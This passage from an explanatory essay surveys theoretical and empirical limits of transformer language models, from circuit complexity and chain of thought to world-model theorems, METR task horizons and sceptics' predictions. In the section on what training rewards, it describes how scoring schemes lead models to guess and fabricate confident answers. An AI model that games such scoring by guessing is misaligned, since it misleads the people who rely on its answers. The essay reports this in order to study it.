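Most researchers believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that it is still unknown whether TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time (in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input's length). The chess result also depends on notation that gives only the starting and ending squares of each move. Ordinary notation names the piece, which may make tracking easier.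 The proof also ignores the draw rules, which would soon end a real game with this much shuffling of pieces.

Limits on handling inputs of unlimited length can also be harmless in practice. Real networks use a fixed number of bits for each number, usually 16. According to the results that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect, this puts them in an even weaker class than TC⁰. Networks in this weaker class cannot determine whether most symbols in an arbitrarily long text are ones, but few people would call that a serious limit on capability.

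### Shortcuts over limited lengths

A network can combine eight swaps in three rounds by merging neighbouring swaps into four rearrangements, then those into two, and those into one. For 1,024 swaps, it needs ten rounds. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that transformers can handle any finite automaton in this way, using a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. Many automata need only a fixed number of layers because they break down into counters and simple memories. This is true of rearrangements of four balls, but not of five.

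*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) calculates that 32 layers are enough to track the state of a finite automaton over 107 tokens, and that 80 layers are enough for about 440,000. Having 2.5 times as many layers therefore allows tracking over an input about 4,000 times as long.

These figures are more reassuring for small automata than for chess. In the construction by Liu and colleagues, automata with more states need wider networks. The puzzle with five balls has 120 states, but chess has far more positions than any network has weights. A chess network would need a more specific shortcut. For example, it could link each move to the previous move of the same piece, then double the length of the links in each round. This would let it trace a piece through sixteen moves in about four rounds.

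Even when a shortcut exists, training may not find it. Liu and colleagues trained networks with up to 16 layers on sequences of 100 tokens from a variety of automata. For every finite automaton they tried, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences, even for five balls. But accuracy dropped on longer sequences and on unfamiliar mixtures of tokens. Networks trained to determine whether a string of random bits contained an odd number of ones seemed to count the ones and then recall whether that count was odd. Only about one in 25,000 random 100-bit strings contains 70 or more ones, so such counts were very rare in training.

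Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal measured how many layers a transformer needed to reach 90% accuracy on puzzles like the one with the balls. Longer sequences required more layers, even for a puzzle that fixed-depth circuits can solve. A recurrent network, which carries its state forward from one token to the next, needed only one layer at every length. The limit on a single pass is therefore probably real, but in games of ordinary length, brittle shortcuts are a more likely cause of errors.

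### How written steps lift the bound

A chain of thought gives a transformer more sequential steps of computation. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much this adds to what a transformer can compute on an input of n tokens.

| Steps written | Steps if n = 1,000 | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
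| About log n | 10 | Little or nothing more |
| About n | 1,000 | Tracking the state of any finite automaton |
| About n² | 1 million | Deciding whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | depends on the power | Every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Their proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine and never stores the tape. To recover a cell's contents, it finds the last step at which the machine visited that cell and reads what the machine wrote there. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers can carry out any computation a Turing machine can if there is no limit on the number of steps.

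These proofs use a slightly idealised transformer and show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. A real model also makes mistakes in its written steps, and one that writes a million tokens to answer one question may be too expensive to use. But the results undermine the comparison with a straight line. A line can't become a parabola whatever values a and b take, but with the right weights a transformer with a chain of thought can track a chess game of any length.

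The limit on what a network can compute in a single pass also depends on its design. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three quarters of the attention layers in a 7-billion-weight transformer with recurrent ones. In theory, such a hybrid can track states that a transformer cannot, and can solve some problems in running code that neither kind of layer can solve alone. The hybrid matched the original's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. Its greater theoretical power to run code did not translate directly into better programming. It scored 17.1 on coding tasks after the main stage of training, compared with 19.6 for the transformer, and 32.9 after the next stage, compared with 32.1.

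### What examples can teach

Even a network with unlimited computing power has to learn the rules from examples. Balogh and Jelasity cite two theorems about such learning. Gold proved in 1967 that no method can learn to identify every regular language (a set of sequences that some finite automaton accepts) from valid examples alone. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, under reasonable assumptions, a method can learn to produce valid sequences and no invalid ones.

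To see the difference, suppose the turnstile can store up to k unused coins, each of which allows one push. The limit k might be any positive whole number, or there might be no limit. A learner sees more and more valid logs and has to work out which turnstile produced them.

No learner gets every case right. Suppose the learner decides, after finitely many logs, that there is no limit, and the longest run of stored coins in those logs is seven. A turnstile with a limit of seven could have produced the same logs and might never produce anything else. If the learner sticks to its decision, it is wrong about that turnstile. If it goes back to "seven" when longer runs fail to appear, an unlimited turnstile can make it switch answers again and again.

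Writing valid logs is much easier. A cautious learner can assume that the limit is the highest number of stored coins the logs have required so far. The real limit is at least that high, so everything the learner writes is valid, though it may leave out many valid logs. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method eventually achieves something similar for far more general lists of possible languages, but it may make mistakes at first, and there is no way to know when it has made the last one.

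Gold's result is therefore a weak basis for a limit on capability. A model can play chess without being able to produce every legal game. The difficulty also disappears if the list of possible turnstiles is finite, or if someone marks invalid logs as invalid. Reinforcement learning provides such corrections when it penalises illegal moves. However, Kleinberg and Mullainathan do not show that ordinary training produces a sound model, and none of Balogh and Jelasity's 24 chess networks was sound.

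### What training rewards

The cautious learner assigns zero probability to logs that go beyond what it has seen. Next-token training penalises this, and it does little to remove a general-purpose model's last few illegal chess moves. A language model's world model can therefore stay inaccurate even if the weights could hold an accurate one and the training examples are sufficient.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) makes a related argument about false statements. No general rule separates a stranger's real birthday from a plausible wrong date, so a model that always gives a date will sometimes be wrong. The paper argues that later training and testing then sustain this habit. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. If a wrong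 answer loses nine points, guessing raises the model's average score only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. The paper recommends penalizing wrong answers in this way.

Developers can change these incentives, for example by penalising confident mistakes. Doing so is expensive, so many gaps may remain for a long time. But a gap that more training could close is not a limit in Kreinin's sense.

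### Does competence require an accurate model?

The argument for a limit also assumes that some tasks require an accurate world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this. An agent there is any rule that chooses an action given a goal and the history so far. A goal is either a sequence of up to n subgoals that the agent has to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent is competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

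Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. Richens and colleagues show that anyone can calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method has the agent choose between two mutually exclusive goals. Suppose a worn turnstile sometimes takes a coin without unlocking. One goal might be for this to happen at most 20 times in 100 tries, and the other for it to happen more than 20 times. A competent agent picks the goal that is more likely to be met. We can estimate how often the turnstile fails by changing the number 20 and seeing where the agent switches goals. An agent with no information about the failure rate could not choose well.

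The table shows the largest possible error for an agent with δ = 0.1, in percentage points.

| Subgoals | Error for an event with a 50% chance | Error for an event with a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 23.6 | 4.7 |
| 101 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,001 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| 10,001 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

An agent that can handle 101 subgoals must know the probabilities of common events fairly well, but it may still treat an event with a 1% chance as impossible. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited skill or short horizons need to learn only the more common transitions. They also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes does not need to learn the transition probabilities.

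Sceptics can use this theorem to argue that lasting errors limit competence. If an agent's choices imply a probability of 40% for an event that has a 50% chance, then with δ = 0.1 it cannot be competent at all goals with more than 56 subgoals. Halving the error raises this bound about fourfold. Richens and colleagues similarly conclude, under the heading "Limits on strong AI", that an agent can generalise only as far as it can learn how the world works. Where nobody can learn the dynamics in advance, they expect the agent to need some learning during the task.

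Optimists can read the theorem in the other direction. If language-model agents become reliable at longer and more varied tasks, they must have learned more accurate models of those tasks, whether or not anyone has found the models inside them. The theorem links competence to accuracy but sets no limit on accuracy, so whether capability has a limit depends on how accurate the world models can get.

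The theorem assumes that the world has finitely many states, that the agent can fully observe them, and that probabilities never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to hidden states, agents that act partly at random and less general agents. The theorem also assumes that an agent never fails completely at any goal, which may not be true of real agents. Richens and colleagues tested agents that break this assumption in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. All their trained agents failed completely at some goals, but the models extracted from them were still accurate on average, and more accurate for agents that could handle longer goals.

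This kind of world model also differs from the one Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define, because it describes how the state changes and exists in the agent's choices as a whole, not necessarily in a network's activations. A search procedure that plays using one of Gemini's game programs could therefore satisfy the theorem without using a network. Richens and colleagues add that their proof does not show that an agent uses its model to plan.

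### People's models are imperfect too

Research on planning supports libraryofbabel's remark that people's world models are imperfect too. Ho and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, had people find routes through mazes with obstacles and then asked how aware they had been of each obstacle. People were more aware of obstacles that mattered for their route and often disregarded the others. Ho and colleagues argue that people keep a detail in mind only if it improves the plan enough to be worth the effort.

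A model can be useful without being accurate everywhere, so errors alone do not show that a system is incapable. The calculation for rare events supports this, since even a competent agent can be wrong about them.

But people's simplifications differ from many of the errors in language models. Someone who ignores an obstacle can look again when the route changes and include it in the next plan. The taxi networks trained on efficient routes made no such correction, and most of their rides failed after a few detours. Their errors depended on what the training data had covered, not on what the current ride required. If two models contain the same number of errors, the one whose errors interfere with the task is worse than the one that only leaves out irrelevant details.

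This difference is smaller for a system that can check its work. A chatbot that writes down the board, or an agent that runs a program's tests, can go back to details it missed. People rely on similar help when they look at the board or take notes.

### Kreinin's predictions

Kreinin's best-known prediction from August 2025 is that language models will never handle large code bases "autonomously". The theorems suggest a limit on one pass through a transformer, but programming agents write intermediate steps, run code and read the results, so the theorems do not support "never" in the sense of his straight line.

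METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, provides more direct evidence on this prediction than chess does. It estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In its January 2026 table, its estimate for GPT-5, released in the same month as Kreinin's essay, was about three and a half hours. A later correction lowered such estimates by up to 20%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure longer times.

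This trend counts against Kreinin but does not refute him. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, and a model that succeeds half the time still needs someone to catch its failures. Maintaining a large code base requires keeping many decisions consistent over months or years. Kreinin also did not define "large" or "autonomously", so people could disagree about whether a given project counts.

He also predicted at least one breakthrough in world models, which would let a system model an unfamiliar world from whatever data it gets. Gemini's programs for newly invented games fall short of this, because Gemini needed a description of the rules. But an existing language model wrote them, whereas he expected the breakthrough to come from something new.

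He also predicted that language models will never reliably detect gaps in their knowledge or stop producing fabrications. This prediction has held up better, as OpenAI's warning about possible errors in its model's mathematical manuscripts suggests. But if Kalai and colleagues are right, some of the problem comes from how people score the answers, so it may shrink without a different kind of model.

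Kreinin predicts that models will always teach standard material well but fail at basic new questions. This prediction is harder to check. He concedes that it is hard to know what is new to a model, and he doubts that anyone can discuss real rates of success and failure, "because who's keeping score?" METR now keeps score for one kind of work, but there is no agreed list of basic questions that no model has seen.

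Kreinin foresaw that people might protect his predictions by saying that any system that succeeded was not a true language model. Hybrid networks are a mild test of this because they still predict the next token, but some of their layers carry a state forward in a way that a transformer's do not. If they tracked programs much better, Kreinin could say that the transformer had needed replacing, while his critics could say that language models had improved.

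### LeCun, Marcus and Sutton

Better-known sceptics object to language models on different grounds. The French magazine Alliancy's article *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) quotes LeCun as calling them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He wants systems to learn from video and other sensory data by predicting abstract features of what will happen, instead of every word or pixel. His objection concerns what a system learns from and what it predicts. Text can describe chess and mathematics completely, so good results in them do little to answer it.

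Marcus wants AI systems to have explicit models of the world that they can inspect and update, and he favours combining neural networks with symbolic programs. He sees language models' growing use of such programs as support for his view. A language model that writes and runs a correct program for a game could meet his demand, even if its own activations represent the rules only roughly. In September 2026, he still disputed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached general intelligence.

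Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen. In his view, they also lack a real goal, so nothing that happens in the world can show whether they acted well. Training on checked answers gives a model something like a goal in mathematics and programming, but the learning stops when the developers freeze the weights. Sutton wants agents that keep learning from the results of their own actions, an ability that libraryofbabel thought language models lacked most.
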